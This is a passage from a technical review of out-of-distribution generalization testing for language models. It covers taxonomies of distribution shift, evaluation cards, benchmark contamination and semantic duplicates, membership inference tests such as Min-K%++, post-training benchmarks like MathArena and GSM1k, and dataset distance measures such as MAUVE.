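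Researchers seldom use concept shift as a test because it is unclear what a good model should do. If "it doesn't run" was always a complaint in training but is praise in a mascara review, and nothing in the test input mentions mascara, even a model that learned its task perfectly will answer wrongly. Researchers can train the model further on the new data, or they can add the missing information to the input, for example by putting the word "mascara" before the review. Adding the information turns the concept shift into a covariate shift, or into no shift at all if both products were marked in the same way during training.

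Missing information may also explain why concept shift is more common in some fields than in others. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, report that covariate shift dominates in images and text, while concept shift is widespread in tabular data such as records of accidents or taxi rides. They suggest that these tables often omit variables that affect the answer.

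### Five axes for describing a test

Hupkes and colleagues classify tests of generalization along five axes, one of which is the statistical type of shift. The others are why researchers ran the test, what kind of generalization they wanted to see, the source of the shift, and its locus, meaning the stages of training or testing between which the data differ. The last column below shows how these axes apply to BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI and tested on HANS.

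| Axis | Categories | BERT on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical use; comparison with human cognition; whether the model learned the intended task; fairness | Whether the model learned the intended task |
| Kind of generalization | To new combinations of parts, grammatical structures, tasks, languages or domains; robustness to accidental cues in the training data | Robustness |
| Type of shift | Covariate; concept; full; multiple; assumed | Covariate |
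| Source | Different natural corpora; one natural corpus, split artificially; one natural set and one generated set; generated data only | One natural set and one generated set |
| Locus | Training and test; fine-tuning and test; pretraining and fine-tuning; pretraining and test; several at once | Fine-tuning and test |

The source determines how much the tester can control. Two natural corpora usually differ in many ways at once, so a drop in score could have many causes. With generated data, the tester can change one thing at a time, but the result may not carry over to ordinary text.

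Hupkes and colleagues describe the source formally with a rule for dividing data. They imagine a base distribution that covers all the data in an experiment, and a property τ (tau) of each example. A rule f returns "true" or "false" for each value of τ, and it decides which examples go into which set:

p(x_train, y_train) = p(x, y | f_train(τ) = true)

p(x_test, y_test) = p(x, y | f_test(τ) = true)

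In a translation test, τ could be sentence length, with sentences of up to 20 words for training and longer ones for testing. It could also be a property that can't be determined from the input, such as the date of a text, or one that depends on the model, such as how early in training the model learned the example.

To guarantee a covariate shift, a tester can split on a τ that the input reveals, such as sentence length. Splitting a translation dataset by length changes which sentences go where, but not their correct translations. A split by date gives no such guarantee, because "Who is the prime minister?" may appear on both sides with different correct answers.

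"Assumed shift" covers studies in which researchers say they test generalization but neither check how the test data differ from the training data nor cite earlier work that did. Some consider a difference plausible on linguistic grounds, and others have no access to the training data, as with BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. The website of GenBench, the project behind the taxonomy, says the category is included "hopefully temporarily". The other categories, such as covariate shift, describe a relation between two sets of data, while "assumed" describes how much anyone knows about that relation. A test can be designed as a covariate shift without anyone having checked that the shift is there, so it is better to record the type of shift and the evidence for it separately.

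To encourage authors to report all this, Hupkes and colleagues propose evaluation cards. A card is a grid that lists the categories on each axis. The author gives each experiment a symbol and puts it beside the categories that apply. In their sample card, a triangle stands for a study that fine-tunes several pretrained models on one language and tests them on another. It appears twice under type of shift, once for the change of language after fine-tuning and once for the change of task after pretraining. Readers can quickly see what a paper tested and what it left out. But the card doesn't show how large the shift was, a limitation the researchers acknowledge for the whole taxonomy, and it has no place for evidence.

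### Common and rare combinations

*A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (Hupkes and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023) covers over 700 experiments. The proportions here come from its preprint, which classifies 619 experiments from 449 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. They describe the field up to about 2022.

The vast majority of experiments involved covariate shift. Generalization to new domains was the most common kind tested, in more than 30% of experiments, and only 3% were motivated mainly by fairness. Almost half used natural corpora that nobody had deliberately split, and 11% used only generated data. Most tested a shift between training and test data, or between fine-tuning and test data, and few covered more than one stage.

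Tests of new combinations of parts mostly used generated data, but tests of robustness, new tasks and new languages almost never did. Only generalization to new tasks was often tested from pretraining onward. The researchers knew of very few studies that compared results on generated and natural data. This is a serious gap because over 20% of the studies with a practical motivation used artificial splits or generated data, and it is hard to say how much their results matter in practice without such comparisons.

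Assumed shifts occurred mostly between pretraining and test, and their share had risen in recent years. Hupkes and colleagues call this rise a move in the wrong direction and suspect it is caused by the growing use of very large training corpora, which are often unpublished.

The search may have distorted some of these proportions because it selected papers with "generalization" or a related word in the title or abstract. Studies of new languages often use the term "transfer" instead. The researchers suspected that they had missed fairness studies for a similar reason.

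### Background and semantic features

If most tests on text are covariate shifts, the label does little to tell them apart. Arora and colleagues divide the features of a text into background features, φ_b, which are equally common whatever the correct label, and semantic features, φ_s, which are not:

p(φ_b(x) | y) = p(φ_b(x))

p(φ_s(x) | y) ≠ p(φ_s(x))

A background shift occurs between film reviews and book reviews, where "movie" changes to "book" but words of praise such as "best" stay much the same. A semantic shift occurs when a flight-booking system gets a new class of request, such as one for meal vouchers. The researchers leave out changes of task because users usually know what a system is for.

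This division helps with choosing a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but it is less useful for predicting how much accuracy a model will lose. Arora and colleagues class both of the following examples as background shifts. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on film reviews scored 93.8% on other film reviews and 94.4% on Yelp's reviews of businesses. Another, fine-tuned on the NLI dataset SNLI, fell from 90.1% to 67.5% on RTE, an NLI dataset from a different domain.

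Shortcuts do not fit well into the division between semantic and background features, because the same shortcut can be semantic in one dataset and background in another. In MNLI, full word overlap is more common among entailed pairs, so it counts as a semantic feature. In HANS, it is equally common with both labels, which makes it a background feature.

### Diversity and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues classify image datasets by two types of shift. Diversity shift comes from features that occur only in the training data or only in the test data. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but are connected with the label in different ways. Their standard example of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where color predicts the label well in training but the connection is reversed in the test. In language data, legal terms in the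 test set would be a diversity shift for a model trained on news, while word overlap in HANS is a correlation shift.

To measure the two types of shift, let p and q be the probabilities in the training and test data, and let z be a feature that is not a reason for the label. S is the set of values of z that occur in only one of the two datasets, and T is the set of values that occur in both.

diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

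correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

Both measures range from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either set. In practice the tester has no list of features, so Ye and colleagues train a neural network to predict whether an example comes from the training data or the test data, then apply the formulas to the features the network has learned to use.

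They checked the method on versions of Colored MNIST. The correlation between color and digit was 0.1 in the training data. When the correlation was 0.9 in the test data, the estimated correlation shift was 0.67. This estimate fell steadily to zero as the test correlation approached 0.1, while the estimated diversity shift stayed at zero throughout. When they instead colored the test digits blue, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93 and the estimated correlation shift was zero. Two general measures of the distance between distributions barely changed when the correlation changed.

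The distinction matters because methods that help with one kind of shift may not help with the other. Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with 15 methods that are meant to improve out-of-distribution performance, on four image datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. A method gained a point for each dataset on which it beat ordinary training by more than the margin of error, and lost a point for each on which it fell equally short. These five did better than ordinary training on one kind:

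| Method | Diversity shift (4 datasets) | Correlation shift (3 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 |

None of the 15 methods came out ahead on both types of shift. Seven image datasets are too few to rank the methods, and the researchers warn against reading the scores as a ranking. But the reversal is a good reason to distrust a single average over all kinds of out-of-distribution data.

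The formulas are a poor guide to difficulty, as HANS illustrates. Take full word overlap as the only feature, with the values "yes" and "no", so that sums replace the integrals. About 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs have full overlap (2,419 of 392,702), compared with every pair in HANS. Entailment is correct for 89% of these pairs in MNLI and 50% in HANS. The correlation shift is therefore

½ × √(0.0062 × 1) × (0.39 + 0.39) ≈ 0.03

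The correlation shift between MNLI and HANS is close to zero, yet BERT got most of the non-entailed pairs in HANS wrong. The square root in the formula makes the value small because MNLI has few pairs with full word overlap, where every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The diversity shift is about 0.5, but only because HANS lacks the pairs without full overlap that make up nearly all of MNLI. Ye and colleagues say that the size of a shift does not show how hard it is to generalize across it.

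Papers differ on how diversity shift and correlation shift relate to the statistical types. Ye and colleagues assume that one fixed rule assigns the labels in both sets. If so, p(y | x) never changes for a complete input x, and both kinds are covariate shifts. A correlation shift still changes p(y | z), the connection between one feature z and the label. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, treat diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift, but attribute correlation shift to a hidden variable connected with both the feature and the label. They cut regions out of 40 tabular datasets, trained on the rest and tested on the missing regions. Their model's performance dropped less than that of LightGBM, a widely used alternative, and they claim this advantage only for diversity shift.

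### New domains and changed proportions

Datasets can also be divided into those that test domain generalization and those that test subpopulation shift. In domain generalization, the test data come from groups absent from training. In subpopulation shift, the groups were present in training but in different proportions, and there is usually a cue that works for the majority group but misleads on others. Yu and colleagues explain that researchers typically report average accuracy for domain generalization and worst-group accuracy for subpopulation shift.

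WILDS, a benchmark of ten tasks, includes text datasets for each type of shift. One splits Amazon reviews by reviewer, so a model can be tested on people whose reviews it has never seen. Another, CivilComments, is used to test whether a model can identify toxic online comments. Toxicity in these comments is correlated with mentions of demographic groups, such as those defined by gender or race, so a classifier may treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.

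This division is useful mainly for choosing a score. Suppose a model is right on 95% of comments from a group that makes up 90% of the data, and on 50% of the rest. Its average accuracy is 90.5%. If the proportions are reversed, the average falls to 54.5%, although accuracy on each group is unchanged. Worst-group accuracy is 50% in both cases, so it would have shown the weakness before the proportions changed.

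Farquhar and Gal name four kinds of out-of-distribution data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic. Judging by the names, training sentences with typing errors added would be transformed data, and book reviews would be related data for a model trained on film reviews. These categories describe how the test data relate to the training data rather than which probabilities differ, so they can be used alongside the statistical types.

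### When the instruction is part of the input

The statistical types of shift date from when each model had one task. A classifier received a sentence and returned a label, and the input didn't include the task. If the task changed from sentiment classification to toxicity classification, the correct label for "You are an idiot" changed from "negative" to "toxic", which is a concept shift.

A chat model receives the instruction as part of its input, so "Is this positive or negative? You are an idiot" and "Is this toxic? You are an idiot" are different inputs, each with one correct answer. Switching between them changes p(x) but not p(y | x), so the change of task is a covariate shift, or no shift at all if training covered both instructions in the same proportions. Hupkes and colleagues make this point about prompting in general.

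Changing the rules of a task also causes no concept shift if the prompt states the new rules. For example, the prompt "In this game the lower card wins. I have a nine and you have a four. Who wins?" contains everything that determines the answer. If the tester left out the first sentence but still marked "you" as correct, the model's failure would not be evidence about its reasoning. For chat models, concept shift remains only where the prompt omits something that determines the answer, such as the date in a question about the current prime minister.

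But calling the card game a covariate shift doesn't make it easy. Hupkes and colleagues describe covariate shift as the easiest type to handle without further training, which was reasonable when the category contained mainly changes of topic and style. Once it also includes new tasks, reversed rules and altered riddles, the label is of very little use for predicting whether a model will handle the shift.

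The type of shift also depends on what y stands for. During pretraining, a model learns which words are likely to come next, and these may not form a correct answer. For example, people who quote the opening of a famous riddle usually go on to give the famous answer. If a tester changes one detail so that this answer is wrong, the result is a covariate shift when y means the correct answer. But when y means the next words in the text, p(y | x) may also change, because web pages may continue the altered riddle with the old answer. Hupkes and colleagues accordingly list changes in language modeling among their examples of full shift. Testers of chat models should state which meaning of y they are using.

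Worked examples in a prompt are also part of the input x. They don't change the model's parameters, so the locus of the shift is still between pretraining and test. But they can make the test data much more familiar, as when a model was tested on HANS with examples from HANS in its prompt.

### Seven tests compared

The table below applies these distinctions to seven tests. Besides those already described, it includes BOSS, a benchmark of five language tasks and 20 datasets, and COGS, in which a model translates sentences into formal statements of their meaning. For the news test, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the five most frequent topics in a collection of HuffPost articles and tested it on the other 36. Contrast sets are existing test questions with small edits that usually change the right answer.

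| Test | Ability tested | What changes | Statistical type | Source | Locus | Evidence that the shift is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Judging what follows from a sentence | Overlap stops predicting entailment | Covariate, some label shift | Natural training set, generated test | Fine-tuning and test | Strong: counts of overlapping pairs in MNLI |
| BOSS | Varies over five tasks | Origin of the text | Covariate, by convention | Natural corpora | Fine-tuning and test | Moderate: low measured similarity between paired datasets |
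| CivilComments | Recognizing toxic comments | Weight given to each group mentioned | Mainly covariate | Natural corpus | Fine-tuning and test | Strong: the groups are labeled |
| News topics | Noticing an unknown topic | Topics absent from fine-tuning | Covariate and extreme label shift | Natural corpus, split by topic | Fine-tuning and test | Strong for fine-tuning, unknown for pretraining |
| COGS | Combining known parts | Combinations of words and structures | Covariate | Generated data only | Training and test | Strong: the designers control both sets |
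| Contrast sets | Same as the original test | A detail that alters the answer | Covariate | Edited test questions | Usually fine-tuning and test | The edit is known, its rarity in training often isn't |
| Altered riddles | Reasoning against a remembered answer | A detail that alters the answer | Covariate for correct answers, possibly full for next words | Edited familiar text | Pretraining and test | Usually assumed |

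The statistical type is "covariate" in every row, so that column doesn't distinguish between the tests. The columns for what changes and for evidence are more informative. Evidence of a shift is strongest where researchers chose both the training and the test data, and weakest for altered riddles, where the relevant training data are a large part of the web. Confirming that shift would require showing that the original riddle is common in the pretraining text and the altered version is rare. The evidence for BOSS is in between. BOSS pairs datasets with low semantic similarity, measured by comparing numerical representations of their sentences. This shows that the texts differ, but not that they differ in a way that matters for the task.

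The grid below sets the eight inference abilities defined earlier against the types of shift, which makes the gaps easier to see. Each test is placed where it fits best, and the grid adds the move from SNLI to RTE.

| Ability | New topic or kind of text | Familiar cue becomes misleading | New combinations or greater length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using negation, quantifiers and conditionals | | | |
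| Combining known parts | | | COGS |
| Carrying out more steps | | | |
| Reasoning against remembered facts | | Altered riddles | |
| Ignoring irrelevant material | | | |
| Choosing a strategy | | Altered riddles | |
| Withdrawing a conclusion | | | |
| Recognizing that nothing follows | SNLI to RTE | HANS | |

Contrast sets have no fixed place because each one tests the same ability as the test it was adapted from. CivilComments and the news topics are missing because classifying comments and articles is not one of the eight abilities. BOSS would need a separate entry for each of its tasks.

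An empty cell means that none of these few tests covers the combination. Other datasets may cover it, so a tester would have to look for them before building a new one. To test whether a model withdraws a conclusion in a longer text, the tester could write a story that says at the start that Pip is a bird, continues for thirty sentences about other matters, and then mentions that Pip is a penguin. A matching story in which Pip turns out to be a sparrow would reveal a model that withdraws its conclusion whenever new information appears. To test whether a model recognizes that nothing follows, the tester could use a chain of ten comparisons with one link missing, alongside complete chains of the same length.

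A dataset also fills a cell for only one locus. HANS fills its cell for models fine-tuned on MNLI, but that cell is still empty for chat models.

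## How can a test be shown to be new to a model trained on much of the web?

HANS can be shown to be out of distribution for a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI, because anyone can open MNLI and count the overlapping pairs. This check is usually impossible for a chat model because its training data are unpublished, and testers tend to assume a distribution shift without verifying it.

How much outsiders can check depends on the stage of training. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a stage's data fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative part, and unobservable if there is no sample. The stage also matters for interpreting a failure. A coding instruction in an odd format may resemble plenty of pretraining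 text but nothing in the fine-tuning data. A model that gets it wrong may have the knowledge to write the code but fail to follow the instruction.

### Copies, paraphrases and equivalent questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. Suppose a test includes this question: "A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 40 rolls. How many are left?" The training data could make this question easier for the model in three ways.

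| In the training data | Example | Why the test becomes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same question with its answer, 8 | The model can repeat the answer without doing the sum |
| Paraphrase | "From 6 trays of 8 rolls, a baker sells 40. What remains?" | The remembered answer still works if the model connects the two wordings |
| Structurally equivalent question | "A library has 5 shelves of 30 books and lends out 90. How many remain?" | The answer is different, but the model can reuse the method |

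Developers mostly look for exact copies of test items in the training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting these can leave paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data that still lead a model to the right answer.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a "semantic duplicate" of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question. Semantic duplicates include paraphrases and equivalent questions. For example, one question in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The researchers found a function in a training set that does the same job with different code.

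To measure the effect, they fine-tuned Olmo 3, whose training data is public, on duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions and tested it on both halves. They did this with MBPP and with MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Without this fine-tuning, the model scored 66.0% on MuSR and 46.4% on MBPP.

| Fine-tuned on | MuSR, duplicated half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, duplicated half | MBPP, other half |
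|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | – | 48.8 |

On MuSR, training on half of the questions improved scores on the other half just as much, so removing the duplicates of one question would not have made that question a fair test. Training on texts about similar topics hardly helped. But on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates gave almost no benefit, and one kind lowered the score.

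Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalization" if it spreads to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They have little evidence that the gains stop there. The MuSR gains did not carry over to a set of detective stories, but the model scored 28% on those, close to the 24% expected from guessing, so the stories may have been too hard for it. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP did raise the score on a related coding benchmark, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like the ordinary learning people do with practice problems. Equivalent questions in training are still a problem if the tester wants to know whether the model can find a method itself, because a good score then shows only that it can reuse one it has practiced.

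The researchers also tested a more realistic rate of duplication, with four duplicates of each MuSR question in half of the benchmark per 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half than the same models fine-tuned on clean data. The rate was an estimate for MBPP, whose simple tasks are common online. The researchers had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so the experiment shows how duplicates at that rate would affect MuSR scores, not how they have affected them.

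### Searching the training data

If the training data are public, researchers can search them to check whether a test is new. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of the data for Olmo 3's later training stages and a random 1% of its pretraining data. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and found the closest matches to each test question. A language model then judged which matches were duplicates.

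They found semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem and 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. They also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic's test set, although the Olmo team had reported scores on it. The team has since fixed this.

The CodeForces figure is less certain than the one for MBPP. In a manual check, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates. At that rate, it would almost always accept at least one of 100 unrelated matches, so the CodeForces figure depends heavily on a second, stronger model that rechecked the accepted pairs. For MBPP, about 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates, far more than such errors could explain.

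Developers often report "decontaminating" their data, usually by removing texts that share a run of words or characters with a test question. When the researchers applied several published filters of this kind to the duplicates they had found, the best one removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters combined removed 10.9% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. A report of decontamination therefore provides very little evidence about duplicates that aren't exact copies.

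Finding no match is also weak evidence that a test is new if the search covers only a sample of the pretraining data. A text that occurs once in the data has a 1% chance of appearing in a 1% sample.

### Questions written after the model

If a model's training data are not public, a tester can use questions that did not exist when training ended. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) does this with mathematics competitions, testing models within hours or days of each event. It also compares models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, using human contestants' scores to adjust for difficulty. Many models did 10 to 20 percentage points better on the 2024 exam than the human scores predicted, and one early Qwen reasoning model did about 40 points better. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition,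 which is consistent with models having trained on the better-known problems.

The date only helps if the model is older than the test. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four competitions from 2025, but it came out after all of them, so that score comes with no such guarantee. (Stronger models have appeared since.)

New competitions can also contain old problems. The researchers found 8 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 online in a similar form, and 1 of the 30 from HMMT. Most of these were easy, and they did not affect the overall results. But competition organizers screen their problems for originality, and a tester who doesn't should expect more overlap. A recent date rules out exact copies if the questions really are new, but it can't rule out equivalent problems.

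### Private questions and GSM1k

Testers can also keep their questions secret, or write a fresh set to compare with a public one. For the best-known comparison of this kind, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 school word problems modeled on the public benchmark GSM8k. Annotators saw three GSM8k problems and, without using a language model, wrote new ones that took the same number of steps to solve. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed.

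A drop in score would mean little if the new problems were harder, so the team checked this in several ways:

- Given four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- Two language models whose training data predate GSM8k did about equally well on both.

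Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, but the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k's test questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 6%, but it still solved over half of the new problems.

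The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough to solve the problems without remembering the answers. The researchers consider the second explanation more likely because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

GSM1k is a good test for memorized answers but a poor one for out-of-distribution ability. It was designed to match GSM8k as closely as possible, so a model trained on thousands of equivalent problems should do equally well on both. Equal scores therefore show that a model did not depend on copies of GSM8k, but not that it could solve an unfamiliar kind of problem.

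Secrecy has other drawbacks. To test a commercial model, the GSM1k team had to send its questions to the developer's servers, so it kept some questions back in case the rest leaked. Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders can't verify results on private benchmarks, and that the owners may give only some companies access.

A program can generate new questions with less effort. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, built random arithmetic expressions of any chosen length. A long expression is almost certainly new to a model, even though the model has seen arithmetic before. The accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models fell steadily as the expressions grew longer.

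### Completing a question from its opening

Wu and colleagues wanted new questions because they suspected that Qwen2.5 had memorized parts of MATH-500, a popular set of mathematics problems. To check, they gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked for a continuation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and its continuation contained the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any of the questions in LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems.

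The newer set matters because some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each LiveMathBench problem, both models completed 5% of the problems exactly. Without this baseline, a tester could mistake a predictable ending for a memorized one.

A high completion rate is strong evidence that a model has seen the text, but failure is much weaker evidence that the text is new, because the model may have seen a paraphrase or learned the answer without the exact wording. The completion test is also useful for famous riddles, since an altered riddle tests reasoning against memory only if the model remembers the original.

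### Statistical tests for memorized text

Other tests look for weaker traces of memory in the probabilities that a model gives to a text. They are called membership inference attacks because researchers first developed them to study privacy. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the model was trained on the text, few of the tokens that actually appear should have very low probabilities. The Min-K% test therefore averages the log probabilities of the least likely tokens in the text, say the lowest 20%. A higher average suggests that the text was in the training data.

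The weakness is that some texts are hard to predict even after training on them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, correct for this by comparing each token with the alternatives at the same point. If x_t is the actual token and x_<t is the text before it, its score is

z_t = (log p(x_t | x_<t) − μ_t) / σ_t

Here μ_t is the average log probability over possible next tokens, weighted by the model's own probabilities, and σ_t is their standard deviation. The test averages the lowest k% of these scores.

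For example, suppose there are ten possible tokens and the one that appears in the text has a probability of 0.2. If the other nine share the remaining 0.8 equally, the actual token is the most likely one, and its Min-K%++ score is 2.0. If one other token has a probability of 0.7 and the remaining eight share 0.1 equally, the score is about −0.5. Min-K% scores both cases the same, while Min-K%++ counts only the first as a sign that the model was trained on the text.

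These scores require access to the model's probabilities, which an ordinary chat window does not provide. More seriously, the tests may not work. Researchers usually report the probability that a test ranks a text from the training data above one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, found that Min-K%++ averaged about 0.75 on WikiMIA, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. On MIMIR, where the two groups of texts are more alike, it scored 0.51 for web pages, 0.56 for Wikipedia and 0.73 for computer code with one Pythia model.

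WikiMIA uses articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as new ones. A program can correctly sort many of these articles into the two groups by subject and wording alone. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that simple classifiers that did not use the language model outperformed the best tests for memorized text on eight published datasets.

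*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by using models whose training order is public. The developers had shuffled the data before training, so the texts used before any given point in training come from the same distribution as those used after it. The researchers ran six tests, including Min-K%++, on copies of five Pythia models saved partway through training. All the results were between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than chance.

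Those models were small, and most of the texts had probably appeared only about once in training. Methods that compare a model with many others trained for the purpose need more compute and do somewhat better, but *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that their scores stayed below 0.7 in typical training conditions. The scores rose when the models were trained on the same data more than once. A popular benchmark may occur many times on the web, so its questions could be easier to detect than the texts in these experiments.

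Even a better test would need to be calibrated on texts of the same kind that the model has certainly not seen, to measure how often it wrongly flags a text as seen. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can evaluate any such test without a proper sample of these texts. Benchmark makers could provide one by withholding a random selection of questions before publishing the rest. It is mostly too late to do this for existing benchmarks, and a low Min-K%++ score does not prove that a question is new.

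### Training a small model from scratch

Researchers can avoid the problem by training their own model on data that lack a particular feature. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 with essentially no spelling mistakes. Typos were therefore new to this model, and the researchers could choose how many to add. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo did not also change how the text was divided into tokens.

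They then examined the model's internal state with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents that state as a combination of features, most of them inactive at any moment. The number of active features rose almost in proportion to the number of typos. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active than on clean text.

This shows more firmly than any other method here that a test is new, but only for a small model. Larger models have certainly seen typos, and they still do worse when questions contain them. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, all of which are now old models. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a change was new to the model, because the change may just have made the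 question harder to read.

### Measuring the distance between datasets

If testers can't show that a question is absent from the training data, they may try to show that the test is at least far from it. A common measure, which BOSS uses to pair its datasets, compares average embeddings. If a and b are the averages for two datasets, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity between two datasets' average embeddings is 1 if the averages point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. But it can be 1 even when the datasets have no text in common. This happens, for example, if half the texts in one dataset have the embedding (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), while every text in the other has (0.7, 0.7).

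Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, compare whole distributions instead. They designed the measure to compare machine-written text with human text, but it works for any two collections. The tester computes an embedding for each text, groups all the embeddings into clusters and counts what share of each collection falls into each cluster. Call these shares P and Q. They can differ because Q contains texts that are rare in P, or because it lacks texts that are common in P. To capture both, MAUVE compares P and Q with mixtures of the two:

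R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q

KL(P‖R_λ) = Σ_j P(j) log(P(j) / R_λ(j))

The second formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if P and R_λ are the same and grows as they move apart. The sum runs over the clusters j. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the points

(exp(−c KL(Q‖R_λ)), exp(−c KL(P‖R_λ)))

trace a curve, where c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under this curve. It is close to 0 for very different collections and 1 for identical ones. In the example above, it would register the difference as long as the clustering kept the three groups of texts apart.

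Both measures require a sample of the training data, and for most chat models the only available sample, if there is one, comes from fine-tuning. Distance from that sample does not measure distance from the pretraining data. For example, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divide the probability that a pretrained model gives a text by the probability that its fine-tuned version gives it. A high ratio means that the text is unlike the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning Llama 2 on newsgroup posts, they could separate film reviews from the posts perfectly. But film reviews are common on the web, and the method relies on the assumption that the pretrained model already covers human language in general.

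Texts can also be similar without being duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues found that only 60% to 85% of text pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. In their experiments, it was mainly the duplicates that raised scores.

### Is newness a matter of degree?

A question may be new in its wording, numbers, subject or method, but few questions are new in all of these. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 concludes that researchers should stop treating "out of distribution" as a category. On this view, generalization is a spectrum, and what matters is how far a model can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen. Blocking exact copies of test questions is no longer enough, because models can cope with new phrasings and misspellings. Developers who know what a benchmark is like can also create training data to match, so even regularly updated benchmarks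 fail unless they keep changing unpredictably.

The contamination experiments largely support this. The half of MuSR that the model had not been trained on was neither familiar nor really new. The typo results are a reason for some caution, because the models Suresh and colleagues tested could still handle misspellings, but their scores fell by 5 to 16 percentage points.

Measuring how far a test is from the training data requires a unit. Wang, Liu and colleagues define an input as out of distribution for a training stage if its probability under that stage's data is low enough, for instance below a chosen threshold. The probability is a matter of degree, and the threshold gives a yes-or-no answer. But nobody can calculate the probability without a sample of the data. The substitutes measure different things: embeddings mostly reflect topic, and the number of active features reflects how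 unusual the text is for the model. A structurally equivalent question can be far from the original in topic and still reveal the method for solving it. So there is probably no single scale from familiar to new.

Some yes-or-no statements remain useful, such as "nobody had written this question when training ended" or "a search of all the training data found no copy". Each is narrower than "out of distribution", but a tester can check it.

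Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a more basic objection, that developers may not need out-of-distribution ability if they can include every common task in the training data. They accept this as a legitimate goal, but they want researchers who pursue it to say so when they report scores. They also doubt that filling in the gaps between known examples is always as good as generalizing beyond them. The distinction may hardly matter to someone who wants help with a common task, but it matters much more for tasks too rare or too recent for anyone to have collected examples.

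## How can test sets be built from existing text and records of use?

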